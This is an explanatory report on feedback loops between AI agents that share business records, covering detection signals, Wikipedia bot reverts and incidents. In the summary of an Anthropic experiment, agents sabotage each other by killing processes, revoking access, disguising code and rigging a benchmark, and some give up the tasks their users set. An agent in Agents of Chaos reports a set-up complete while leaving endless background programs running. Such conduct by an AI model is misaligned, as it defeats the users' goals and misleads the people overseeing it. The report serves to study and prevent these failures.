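Traders on an exchange know about as little about each other as the wholesaler's agents do. CME publishes prices and quantities but not names, and other traders didn't know how large the seller's order was. But the exchange receives every order for the E-mini, can link each one to an account, and has the authority to stop trading for everyone. The wholesaler's platforms may record only a shared login, and its administrators may not know which agents are running.

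This difference matters for explaining a failure as well as stopping it. Researchers had the account behind every E-mini trade and a record of every change to the order book, yet they still disagree about what caused the crash. A company with only a last-modified field would have much less evidence.

Markets also have a way to recover. When a sound share falls far below its usual price, traders can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. Nobody profits from correcting Northgate's ticket, so a wrong value may stay there until an employee notices it. After the crash, the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the fall. The wholesaler can restore a ticket's old priority, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

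Business agents usually act far more slowly than trading programs. The loop in Northgate's ticket takes an hour per round, so a person could stop it before the second reassignment. Business records also tend to have fewer writers than the thousands of accounts that trade E-minis.

All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, while the same US shares trade on about a dozen. The wholesaler's records are more like the shares, because the customer database, ticket queue, stock list and calendars may belong to different platforms. If one platform paused its agents, those agents could keep writing to the others.

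## What has been observed when AI agents collide?

The programs in the flash crash followed fixed rules and could not investigate why prices were moving. An agent that uses a language model can detect that its change has disappeared, guess who removed it and try something else. Its behavior is hard to predict from a formula for loop gain, so experiments and incident reports matter more.

Direct evidence about business agents would come from a case in which agents from different vendors could change the same record and did not know of each other. No well-documented public case with language models appears to meet all three conditions. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which agents from a single company shared a system without knowing of each other.

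### Three languages for one backend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published that experiment in August 2026 in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend (the part of a web service that users don't see) written in the programming language Python. Each copy was told to move the backend to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

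Suppose the three target languages are Rust, Go and TypeScript. No result suits every agent, as with the priority of Northgate's ticket, so three fixed-rule programs would keep replacing each other's versions until someone stopped them.

With every model tested, the Claude agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the rest by shutting down each other's programs, blocking each other's access and disguising their own code as another agent's. The assumption was false at first, since each agent was only following its orders. But each round of sabotage made it more accurate, and an agent whose programs keep getting shut down has better grounds for suspicion than one whose work was only replaced.

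Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to go on |
| Truce | All agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter another way |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going after four hours |

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

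That figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent ended the conflict by force and only later reversed its actions. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. At a company, an hour-long lockout could cause damage even if the agents then resolved their conflict.

### Guessing at motives

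An agent that reasons about another agent's behavior can break out of a loop like the one over Northgate's priority, and may even recognize the loop. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access because the alternative might be "an infinite deploy war."

Suppose the wholesaler's routing agent uses a language model and finds its Normal priority reversed for the tenth time. If it decides that someone is interfering, it might move Northgate's ticket to a queue that the support agent can't open, which would require only its ordinary permission to move tickets. The loop would stop and the ticket would stay at Normal, but the people who should send the invoice might no longer see it.

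The same agent might instead leave an internal note explaining its rule. In many of the experiment's truces, agents wrote apologies in text files or in the notes that accompany code changes, removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to step in. A note on Northgate's ticket would help only if the support agent reads it and can change its behavior in response. If the agent follows a fixed rule, it will set the priority back to High regardless.

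Agents can also reach agreements their users would not have wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest backend. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. The other two agents lost and gave up the tasks their users had set them. If the wholesaler's purchasing and web-shop agents settled on a stock level in this way, the company would have a stock policy that none of its staff had chosen.

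These results may not apply directly to business software. The agents had far more control over the shared machine than a sales agent normally has over a customer database. The researchers also gave them incompatible orders, so the runs show how agents behave in a conflict, not how often conflicts arise. Anthropic writes that behavior it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe that behavior, so outsiders can't count it as a case.

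All three agents in a run used the same model, and such agents tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents sharing a model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. This similarity might make a truce easier, because each agent can guess how the others will respond to an offer. But agents that act alike can also keep colliding, as the two scheduling agents did. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more from each other. It didn't test Claude against another vendor's agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed groups would make peace more or less often.

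### Crowding without hostility

Agents can get in each other's way without suspecting anyone. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting more often can help one agent get ahead, but when all of them do it, requests fill the queue and little work gets done.

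In the game test, up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. They shared a forum and a code repository, and they knew of each other. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which let others comment on changes before they are merged into the shared code. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

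Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. A company can't count on its agents keeping apart this way. The wholesaler's sales and support agents, for example, both need Northgate's entry. The results also fit those of CoAgent's trials without coordination, although the agents in this test could talk to each other.

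### A faulty reply at Zendesk

A loop in a commercial product disrupted customer service at other companies on 12 March 2026. Zendesk (2026) traced the loop to one AI agent's default reply, which referred to a dialog that was no longer active. The faulty reference made Zendesk's internal services process conversations repeatedly, which overloaded the software that handles chats.

From about 02:23 to 05:50 UTC, some customers across Zendesk's European region had slow or failing chats and emails. Zendesk announced the problem at 04:11. Its engineers gave the affected systems more memory and computing power, but the service remained unstable. Adding capacity is a sensible response to a rush of customers, but a loop can use up the added capacity. The engineers eventually changed the code to stop the looping conversations.

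Zendesk then promised to stop conversation loops from running indefinitely and to put a hard limit on automated actions in each conversation. It also planned to isolate faulty bots so that one bot could not affect a whole region, look for similar loops elsewhere and improve its early warnings. These plans suggest that such protections were missing or too weak. Zendesk already limited how many emails it accepted from each user per hour, but this loop ran between internal services, where an email limit would probably have had no effect.

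This is direct evidence that a loop involving a business AI agent can harm many companies at once. It isn't evidence of a conflict between vendors, because Zendesk ran all the software. Its engineers could inspect every part of the loop and change the code. If half of the loop had been in another company's product, they would have seen repeated requests from outside and might have mistaken them for ordinary traffic.

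In *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, Mercer describes a smaller loop within a single product that resembles the echo loops between calendars. The program that monitors pull requests for Claude Code treats the agent's own replies as new feedback. Mercer recommends a rule that ignores comments carrying the agent's automated-reply marker. Like the marks that sync software uses, this rule would not help against another vendor's agent.

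### Agents on a chat server

In February 2026, the Network Science Institute's *Destroyed servers and DoS attacks* reported on what can happen when agents interact. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overloads a system until people can't use it. The article covered *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had email accounts, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own machines.

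The researchers built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and let several people use one agent, against the framework's security advice. Some agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The study aimed to find weaknesses, not to measure how often they occur. A researcher caused the denial of service by sending more than ten emails with large attachments, so it didn't come from agents interacting, despite the headline.

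One of the study's eleven cases involved a loop. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. While doing so, they designed a system for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for.

Accounts of how long the exchange lasted differ widely. The paper version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. The version on the project's website reports about an hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. The website's figure is probably more accurate, because the site links to the raw logs. Also, 60,000 tokens over nine days would be fewer than 300 an hour, or only a few short messages.

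Either way, the loop is weak evidence about accidents. Ash and Flux used the same model, knew of each other and had instructions to keep replying. Other incidents in the study are closer to what could happen with shared records:

- Flux saw its own messages on the chat server and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code so that the supposed twin could compare, and it needed about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Business agents that share a login could make the opposite mistake.
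- An agent with orders to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered. The researchers finally told it to answer only unread ones.
- Ash, asked to keep an eye on a file, started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the set-up was complete.

The researchers also had a false alarm before the planned test. The agents' owner saw two of them trading messages, took it for an endless loop and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Even with few agents and a chat log open to everyone, the owner couldn't tell at a glance whether the agents were keeping the exchange going by themselves.

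### The $47,000 bill

The tianpan.co article gives no source for the $47,000 loop it mentions, but the story seems to come from one engineer's account. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on Medium and that the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. Okodi names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*.

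ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes an account of four agents that a team at GetOnStack ran to research market data. According to the account, one agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and they went on like this for 11 days before anyone noticed.

The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 short of the reported $47,000. Okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original account did not list, whereas Anhaia describes the whole $47,000 as spending on language models. The loop lasted 11 days, so if it ended with the fourth week, it began during the third and can't explain why costs rose sevenfold in the second. Perhaps the number of users was growing, or earlier loops went unreported.

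Some details also became more definite as people retold the story. The Tech Startups version gives the four agents the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Okodi uses similar roles but says they are illustrative, because the original doesn't name the agents. Okodi also says that the description of how the loop began is a reconstruction.

ZenML warns that the account is also an advertisement, since GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures. Okodi is also building a monitoring product. The loop may still have happened, and its basic mechanism is plausible. But the account concerns agents that one team designed to talk to each other, so it can't show what happens between agents whose vendors are unaware of each other.

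In a satirical incident report from June 2026, review agents from two competing companies argue on one pull request for 340 comments and run up a bill of $41,255. The mechanism is believable, but the story is fictional and is not evidence that such an argument has ever taken place.

### Two vendors on one pull request

Pull requests are probably the best place to look for real interactions between different vendors' agents, because many are public. The code-hosting site GitHub, which sells the coding agent Copilot, reports in *Agent pull requests are everywhere* that more than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent.

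*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted how often one product's agent reviewed another's work. Of the roughly 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents that the study identified, 45,269 (1.6%) had been reviewed by a different AI product. In all but 117 of these, the two products belonged to different companies. The most common pair was OpenAI's Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer. The number of such pull requests rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

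This is direct evidence that different vendors' agents meet on shared records in large numbers, but the study didn't measure loops. A review becomes a loop only if the author's agent answers each comment with a new change and the reviewer's agent answers each change with a new comment. If the author's agent always responds and the reviewer's agent objects to 90% of the versions it sees, a pull request goes through ten reviews on average, and if the reviewer's agent objects to every version, the exchange never ends. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recorded how many comments the agents made, but many comments could come from one thorough review or from many short rounds.

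In *I Let Agents Write My Code*, the developer Bondarchuk describes a small loop involving two vendors' agents working on the same code. Bondarchuk built a program that passed work between Codex, which wrote the code, and Copilot, which reviewed it. After a coffee break, Bondarchuk found that the program had sent Codex the same feedback four times in a row. But one person had connected the agents and noticed the problem within minutes, and the fault may have been in the connecting program.

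### Why so few cases are on record

The table orders the evidence by how closely it matches agents from separate vendors working on shared business records. The calendar duplicates described earlier come first, although they involve simple sync tools rather than language models.

| Case | Different vendors? | Shared record? | Unaware of each other? | Was there a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate calendar events | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, between sync tools |
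| Bondarchuk's program | Yes | Yes, code | No, one person linked them | Yes, four repeats |
| Reviews counted by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb | Yes | Yes, pull requests | Unknown | Not measured |
| Anthropic's backend experiment | No | Yes, a backend | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Zendesk's outage | No | Conversations inside one platform | No, one company ran everything | Yes |
| The $47,000 account | No, one team's system | Not described | No | Reported by one engineer |
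| Ash and Flux | No | A chat channel | No | Yes, on instruction |

For agents that use language models, the public record contains one small loop between vendors, and one developer set up both sides of it. There are good reasons to think such loops really are uncommon so far. Different vendors' agents rarely worked on the same pull request before 2025, and business agents are at least as new. Many agents work in isolation, and even those that share a record don't necessarily form a loop. People also keep some agents apart, as SaaStr's staff do when they sort the contact lists. Limits that vendors added for other reasons, such as Copilot's limit on moving meetings, can end a loop before anyone notices it.

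There are equally good reasons to think some loops go unreported. Every change in a loop can succeed, so no error message alerts anyone. The team in the $47,000 story reportedly learned of its loop from a bill. Staff who notice something may see only a duplicate meeting or a ticket that keeps changing, and may fix it by switching off one product without learning what the other was doing.

Even in public data, it is hard to tell which agent did what. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb started with about 4.6 million pull requests that seemed to come from AI agents, but they could not firmly attribute 38% of them to a particular product. Outside researchers can at least study GitHub's pull requests and the edits made by Wikipedia's bots. Customer databases are private, and a company gains little by publishing an embarrassing fault in its own. Zendesk had to explain its loop because other companies had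 noticed the outage.

A short list of public cases is weak evidence that these loops are rare. To illustrate with invented rates, if staff noticed one loop in five, traced one in five of those to two vendors' agents, and published one in twenty of the loops they traced, there would be 500 loops for every public case.

Researchers also haven't looked very hard. Microsoft found in its own tests that some risks appear only when agents interact, though its example was a malicious message passed from agent to agent, not two agents changing one record. Yet Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found hardly any tests with several agents in the safety documents that AI developers publish with their models. He reviewed three prominent incidents from the past year, and in all three the danger came from agents working together. Such incidents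 are more likely to attract investigators than two products quietly changing a customer's name back and forth.

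## How can a harmful loop be told apart from ordinary corrections?

A record that keeps changing back and forth may be caught in a loop, but agents also undo each other's changes for good reasons, such as a customer changing their mind. The best evidence on telling the two apart comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers have run more than 1,500 bots that edit the same articles. Many people wrote these bots independently, and Wikipedia stores every version of a page with the name of the account that saved it. The evidence applies to business agents only by analogy, because most of the bots follow fixed rules and none works for a business.

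### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, measured conflict on 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, which are edits that remove another editor's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in those ten years, while the average person reverted other people three times. When two bots kept reverting each other, the typical gap between reverts was a month, and some exchanges lasted years. The researchers concluded that even bots designed to help can end up in continuous disagreement.

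The average of 105 is high partly because bots edit so much. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and according to the study, the higher count doesn't mean bots fight more.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the work on seven language editions, with data up to the end of 2016, and also checked whether the reverted bot ever responded. They found 244,793 reverts between bots in English articles.

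| Reverts between the same two bots on one article | Number of reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no response | 228,198 | 93.2% |
| Two | 13,012 | 5.3% |
| More than two | 3,583 | 1.46% |

In each of the two longest exchanges, a pair of bots reverted each other 41 times on the same article. Most reverts did not follow this pattern. Half of the reverts in English articles came more than 138 days after the edit they removed.

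A Wikipedia page about relations between Japan and the United States shows how routine maintenance can look like conflict. The page is a redirect, which sends readers from one spelling of a title to the article under its current title. In February 2009, somebody renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash, and within five hours Xqbot had pointed the redirect to the new title. Later that year, somebody else removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect. This restored the page's earlier text, so it counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, and Tsvetkova's team had mentioned the two bots in interviews as an example of conflict. But both bots were running the same code to do the same job. Any disagreement was between the two people who renamed the article, and Wikipedia's style guide may have changed between their edits.

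About 94% of the reverts between bots in English articles were repairs to redirects and to links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also noticed that bots working on language links did most of the reverting, but treated the reverts as disagreement.

The first study therefore shows that independently written bots often undo each other's edits over long periods, but not that they were working against each other. Geiger and Halfaker put real conflicts at no more than 4% of the reverts between bots in articles, and probably about 0.5%. Both have worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they weren't fully independent, but they published their data and code. They may have missed some conflicts because they counted only edits that exactly restored an earlier version, and because they know English Wikipedia best.

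They did find real loops. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote some links in a longer form than necessary. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot's next update restored the longer form. Readers see the same text either way, which may explain why the loop lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made as many reverts in four days in July 2016. A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

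### Answered reversals

Counting answered reversals is more useful than counting all reversals, because a plain count doesn't distinguish DarknessBot's repair from one of FrescoBot's corrections. If the sales agent undoes the data-cleaning agent's change, that is a reversal. It is answered if the data-cleaning agent then restores its own value.

The count has to stay with one pair of agents and one field of one record. Tsvetkova and colleagues instead followed each pair of bots across all articles, using a measure called reciprocity:

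reciprocity = number of times the reverting bot changes / (total reverts − 1)

Reciprocity is 1 if two bots take strict turns reverting each other, and 0 if only one of them reverts. But suppose two redirect bots each repair 50 different pages in random order, and each repair undoes the other bot's earlier work. Consecutive reverts will come from different bots about half the time, which gives a reciprocity of about 0.5, although neither bot reverted a revert by the other. A page-by-page count finds no such exchanges, because each page was reverted only once.

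Even when two agents reverse each other's changes, they are often not in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker looked at bot reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, where the same two bots had more than one revert on the same page. Of the 30,642 reverts that met both conditions, only 3,007 were known conflicts, had the word "revert" in their description or could not be classified. Most of the others were again repairs to redirects and language links. When people rename an article back and forth, the bots have to update its redirects each time.

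A similar pattern occurs on pages that work like a ticket queue. On the page where Wikipedia's editors and bots report vandals, Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots. One bot adds a report, an administrator deals with it, and another bot removes it. The wholesaler's support and routing agents could produce thousands of reversals in the same way while doing what the company wants.

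Geiger and Halfaker found no test that works everywhere if it uses only facts such as the time, the page and the accounts involved. They relied heavily on the short description that comes with each edit, searching for more than 60 kinds of wording and checking samples by hand. These descriptions aren't always accurate, because a bot's developer writes them in advance. CyberBot II's edits still carried the description "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was deleting parts of references.

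If many of one agent's changes are reversed and it does not restore them, the agent may be broken rather than caught in a loop, though the reversals may also be a planned clean-up. Newcomb and Mangane, in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, studied four bots' edits from three weeks in January 2019 and found no fights between bots. But one of the four, RonBot, had put many footballers in the wrong category. Of 20 RonBot edits that people had reverted, 18 seemed to come from this fault. In a planned clean-up in March 2013, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, with the community's approval, because a central database had made them unnecessary.

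### Signals in the values

A company has to know who made each change to count answered reversals, but it can find repeats without that information. It can use a state fingerprint, a short code calculated from a record's contents. Identical contents always give the same code, so a repeated code almost certainly means the record has returned to an earlier state. Tsvetkova and colleagues found reverts this way. For a customer record, the calculation should leave out fields such as the last-modified time, or no two versions would match.

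A repeated value is stronger evidence of a loop in some fields than in others. Two unrelated changes will rarely produce the same long address. But a ticket that can only be open or closed returns to an earlier value whenever somebody reopens it, so a repeat there is no reason for concern. Fingerprints can also reveal echo loops, in which two systems keep copying the same value to each other, because the version number keeps rising while the fingerprint stays the same.

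A growing loop may never return to an earlier value, so it needs a different check. Dividing each value by the one before gives the growth per round. In the loop between the purchasing and web-shop agents, orders of 100, 110, 121 and 133 units give a ratio of about 1.1 each time. Real demand rarely grows so evenly. A busy season can still raise orders several weeks in a row, so the company should compare orders with a number that neither agent can change, such as the units customers have paid for. If orders have risen by a third while sales are flat, the agents are probably causing the growth. When the number of tickets is growing, the company can compare tickets opened by agents with those opened by customers.

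### Signals in the timing

People tend to change records at irregular times, whereas a loop often has a steady rhythm set by a timer or by each agent's response time. Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between changes by the average gap shows how regular the changes are. The result is about 1 for changes at random moments and close to 0 for changes on a fixed timer.

Ordinary scheduled work happens at regular intervals too. When an administrator stops the public from editing a Wikipedia page, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the protection ends. Removals peak 7 and 30 days after the notice appears because those are the most common lengths of protection. A loop can be irregular if an agent's language model takes 20 seconds to respond one time and two minutes the next.

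The number of changes per minute is easier to measure but misses slow loops. Config Sync, a Google tool that keeps Kubernetes systems in line with their written settings, uses this signal. According to Google Cloud's *controller fights*, it reports an error when something updates an object more than five times a minute, with a message that this "may indicate" a fight with another controller. Google Cloud's *Config Sync known issues* describes a false alarm in which the tool can appear to be fighting with itself if someone writes out the default value of an optional setting.

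Northgate's ticket, whose priority changed twice a minute, would never have set off that alarm. The detector's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *fight* (2025), describes an adjustable threshold, so an operator can lower it. But a lower threshold also flags records that change often for ordinary reasons.

### Chains of causes

The most direct evidence of a loop is a chain of causes that leads back to the same agent. An origin tag on each change can make these chains visible by recording which agent or event first caused the change. When an agent makes a change in response to another change, it copies the tag. If the data-cleaning agent changes Northgate's name three times under one tag, its first change set off the events that led to the second and third.

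Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a related method in Lambda, a service that runs small programs when certain events occur. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that each event carries a count of how often it has already triggered a program, and that Lambda stops the next run after about 16 in one chain. The ticketing system Jira also limits automation rules that trigger themselves or each other. By default, it stops such a chain after ten runs and marks it as a loop in the audit log, according to Atlassian's *Automation service limits*.

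A chain can also be long on purpose. In *Upgrade Loop Execution Count in Jira Automation* (Hassan, 2023), a user asks how to get around Jira's loop limit, which had stopped a rule that needed to repeat more than ten times. AWS lets customers exempt a program that repeats by design.

Both methods also have gaps that matter for agents from different vendors. Lambda can follow a chain only through certain AWS services and up-to-date software libraries. It cannot follow one that passes through the database DynamoDB, and business agents usually affect each other through a database. Atlassian describes its limit only for Jira's own rules, so an outside agent that reads a ticket and writes to it through the API would probably appear to start a new chain each time.

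### An audit log with one loop

The invented log below covers an hour and a half at the wholesaler. The agents in it pass on origin tags, though few real ones would. Northgate's entry starts with the short name.

| Line | Time | Account | Change | Origin tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Ana | Adds a training day on Tuesday | A1 |
| 2 | 09:02 | Scheduling agent | Moves Ana's meeting with Harbour Hotel from Tuesday to Wednesday | A1 |
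| 3 | 09:10 | Data-cleaning agent | "Northgate" to "Northgate Catering Ltd" | C7 |
| 4 | 09:25 | Sales agent | "Northgate Catering Ltd" to "Northgate" | C7 |
| 5 | 09:40 | Data-cleaning agent | "Northgate" to "Northgate Catering Ltd" | C7 |
| 6 | 09:48 | Ana | Cancels the training day | A2 |
| 7 | 09:50 | Sales agent | Moves the Harbour Hotel meeting back to Tuesday | A2 |
| 8 | 09:55 | Sales agent | "Northgate Catering Ltd" to "Northgate" | C7 |
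| 9 | 10:10 | Data-cleaning agent | "Northgate" to "Northgate Catering Ltd" | C7 |
| 10 | 10:25 | Sales agent | "Northgate Catering Ltd" to "Northgate" | C7 |

In line 7, one vendor's agent reverses the change another vendor's agent made in line 2. But the scheduling agent doesn't respond, and the two moves have different origin tags because Ana caused each of them separately. Like the redirect bots, the agents were acting on a person's decisions.

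| Signal | Northgate's name | Harbour Hotel meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 5 | 1 |
| Answered reversals | 4 | 0 |
| Returns to an earlier value | 5 | 1 |
| Time between changes | 15 minutes every time | 48 minutes, once |
| Origin tags | 1 | 2 |

Growth per round doesn't apply here, because neither the name nor the meeting gets bigger. The other signals all suggest that the changes to Northgate's name are a loop. The four answered reversals and the even gaps would still be strong evidence without origin tags.

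If the wholesaler set an alarm for the third answered reversal, it would go off at line 9, an hour after the loop began. An alarm for the first would go off at line 5, half an hour earlier, but it would also flag more pairs of agents that were following people's decisions. An alarm based only on speed would not work here, because the name changes four times an hour and ordinary work can change a busy customer's record six times an hour.

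### What hides a loop

If the sales and data-cleaning agents share a login called "integration", the log shows one account changing its own work. Analysts often exclude such self-changes. Tsvetkova and colleagues removed them from their data, and Newcomb and Mangane found that they were routine for AvicBot, which updates lists by replacing its own earlier versions. A company that excluded self-changes would discard every log entry from the Northgate loop. This could easily happen, since many companies let agents share accounts.

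When an agent uses an employee's login, people can misread the log in a different way. If the sales agent used Ana's login, lines 4, 8 and 10 would look like Ana's own decisions. A reviewer might conclude that the data-cleaning agent was ignoring an employee, or that Ana couldn't make up her mind.

A loop through three systems can also go unnoticed, because each system's log may record only one agent's changes. Suppose one vendor's agent copies an oven's price from the customer database to the accounts system and adds 2% for card fees. A second agent copies that price to the web shop and adds 1% for packaging. A third copies the web shop's price back to the customer database. In each log, a single agent raises the price by about 3% every round. Nobody reverses anything, so a count of answered reversals stays at zero. Each log shows the steady growth, but the wholesaler would have to combine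 all three logs and match the oven's entries across them to find the cause.

Exact fingerprints can miss a loop when the wording changes slightly. One agent may shorten a customer note to "Prefers calls before noon", and another may restore the longer version in slightly different words each time. Each rewording has a new fingerprint, although the note keeps alternating between the short and long versions. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation helps a little. A language model or a measure of similar meaning can catch more of these loops but causes false alarms.

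In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran a multi-agent stock-market application 1,575 times and found that the agents repeated themselves without making progress in 57 of those runs.

| What the detector looked for | Bad runs it found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Results with similar content | 91% | 16% |
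| Repeated steps, then similar content | 86% | 62% |

Many false alarms came from share prices, because the detector treated the figures for two different companies as similar. Combining the two signals removed most false alarms and missed only slightly more of the bad runs, but more than a third of the remaining alarms were still wrong. The researchers also had complete logs of a single application they had built themselves, whereas a company using seven vendors' products would have much less information.

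Slow loops are hard to find because each round looks like an isolated correction. FrescoBot ran every month or two, so a log covering only the last 90 days would have held between one and three of its corrections to Mathbot's lists. To find such loops, a company has to keep its records of changes for much longer than one round and count changes by round instead of by hour. For each old version, it only needs to keep a fingerprint, a time and an account name, which take up very little space.

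### Pausing one agent

These signals show that two agents' changes are related, but not always that one agent is reacting to the other. Both might be following a third system that nobody has thought of. The wholesaler can check by pausing one agent and watching what the other does.

Suppose an administrator pauses the sales agent at 10:26, just after line 10. If the two agents are in a loop, the data-cleaning agent should restore the full name at 10:40 and then stop changing it. If something else is causing its changes, they will probably continue. The administrator would need to wait several times the usual gap between changes, because a short lull could be due to chance. If changes to the name were arriving at random, four times an hour, the chance of none between 10:40 and 11:40 would be e^−4, or about 2%. Restarting the sales agent provides a second check, because a loop should resume.

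The test works even if the log is poor, the agents share a login, or they keep changing their wording, because the administrator knows which agent is off. It can also work for a loop through three systems, because stopping any one agent breaks the chain.

Pausing one agent may weaken a loop without stopping it immediately. If three purchasing agents each correct 80% of a shortage, the stock swings further each time. Pausing one agent makes the swings shrink over several rounds. An administrator who expected the stock to settle immediately might wrongly conclude that the paused agent hadn't contributed to the swings.

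The test can also make customers wait longer for answers while the support agent is off, and other agents may keep sending it work, which it then has to handle all at once. It is usually better to pause whichever agent the company can most easily do without for a few hours. If the company instead blocks only the agent's changes to one record, an agent that uses a language model may look for a way around the block. For a loop as slow as Mathbot's, the test would take months, so reading both agents' rules would be quicker.

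CyberBot II's developer did something close to this test after several Wikipedia editors reported the problem. The developer switched the bot off, found and fixed the bug, and switched the bot back on. Google Cloud also lists disabling the other controller as one way to end a fight, but as a remedy rather than a test.

### Who can see the whole loop

In the Northgate loop, each agent changes the name 48 times a day. The data-cleaning vendor's dashboard would show 48 corrected names, and the sales vendor's would show 48 names prepared for emails. Neither would show an error. A vendor that charges for each completed task might bill the wholesaler for all 48.

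Testing each agent alone would not reveal the loop. tianpan.co likens agents that pass requests among themselves to a computer network. Routers make local choices, as agents do, and can send data in circles, so engineers built loop protection into the rules routers follow.

Examining an agent's code doesn't solve the problem either. The scanner that Hou and colleagues built first discards harmless repetition, such as reading search results page by page, then looks for paths that lead an agent back to the same costly step without an effective limit. But the code behind the Northgate loop is split between two vendors, and the wholesaler probably has neither half.

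The platform that stores the customer database receives both agents' changes, so its operator could find the loop if the platform keeps a full history and gives each agent a separate login. But the operator couldn't follow the oven price through the accounts system and the web shop. Only the wholesaler has a right to the logs of all three systems, and someone there would have to combine them.

Many companies may have nobody whose job is to tell harmful loops from ordinary corrections. Baron found that security teams lead on agents' identities and access in only 28% of organizations, with the rest of the responsibility spread across other teams. Employees may also not see the changes as they happen, because 70% of organizations let agents act without a person's approval, according to Zorz.

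In every Wikipedia bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, other editors had already noticed the problem and resolved it, although this sometimes took a long time. They could see the full history of each page, and the rules required bot owners to respond to complaints. Mathbot's long conflict with FrescoBot ended after somebody raised it on a public discussion page and a developer changed one of the bots. By contrast, an employee at the wholesaler who noticed Northgate's name changing would have to contact two vendors separately, and each could reply that its agent was working correctly.

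## What can the owner of the records do to prevent loops?

The wholesaler can't edit the code of its seven agents, but it controls which logins can reach its records and, through its platforms, which changes to those records are allowed. The measures below rely on these two powers. To compare them, suppose Northgate's ticket starts at Normal priority and changes 2,880 times a day if nothing stops the support and routing agents. The savings are calculated for this invented company, not measured at a real one.

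### A separate login for each agent

Separate logins let a platform identify which agent is writing, which it must do before it can apply different rules to different agents, but they don't stop loops by themselves. They mostly add administrative work, plus the cost of any extra user licenses.

Platform vendors have begun to ask for distinct agent identities. Salesforce's terms for outside agents, updated in June 2026, require "clear and distinct identities", prohibit agents from sharing credentials, and forbid developers to hide an agent behind a chain of other agents. These are contract terms, so they work only if developers follow them or Salesforce enforces them.

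Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) describes how an administrator of Dataverse, the database behind many of Microsoft's business applications, can create a user for each agent and give it a role that covers only the data it needs. Microsoft says that companies can then tell an agent's changes from those of people and ordinary programs. In August 2026, the feature was still a public preview, which Microsoft offered for evaluation with a warning that its functions might be restricted.

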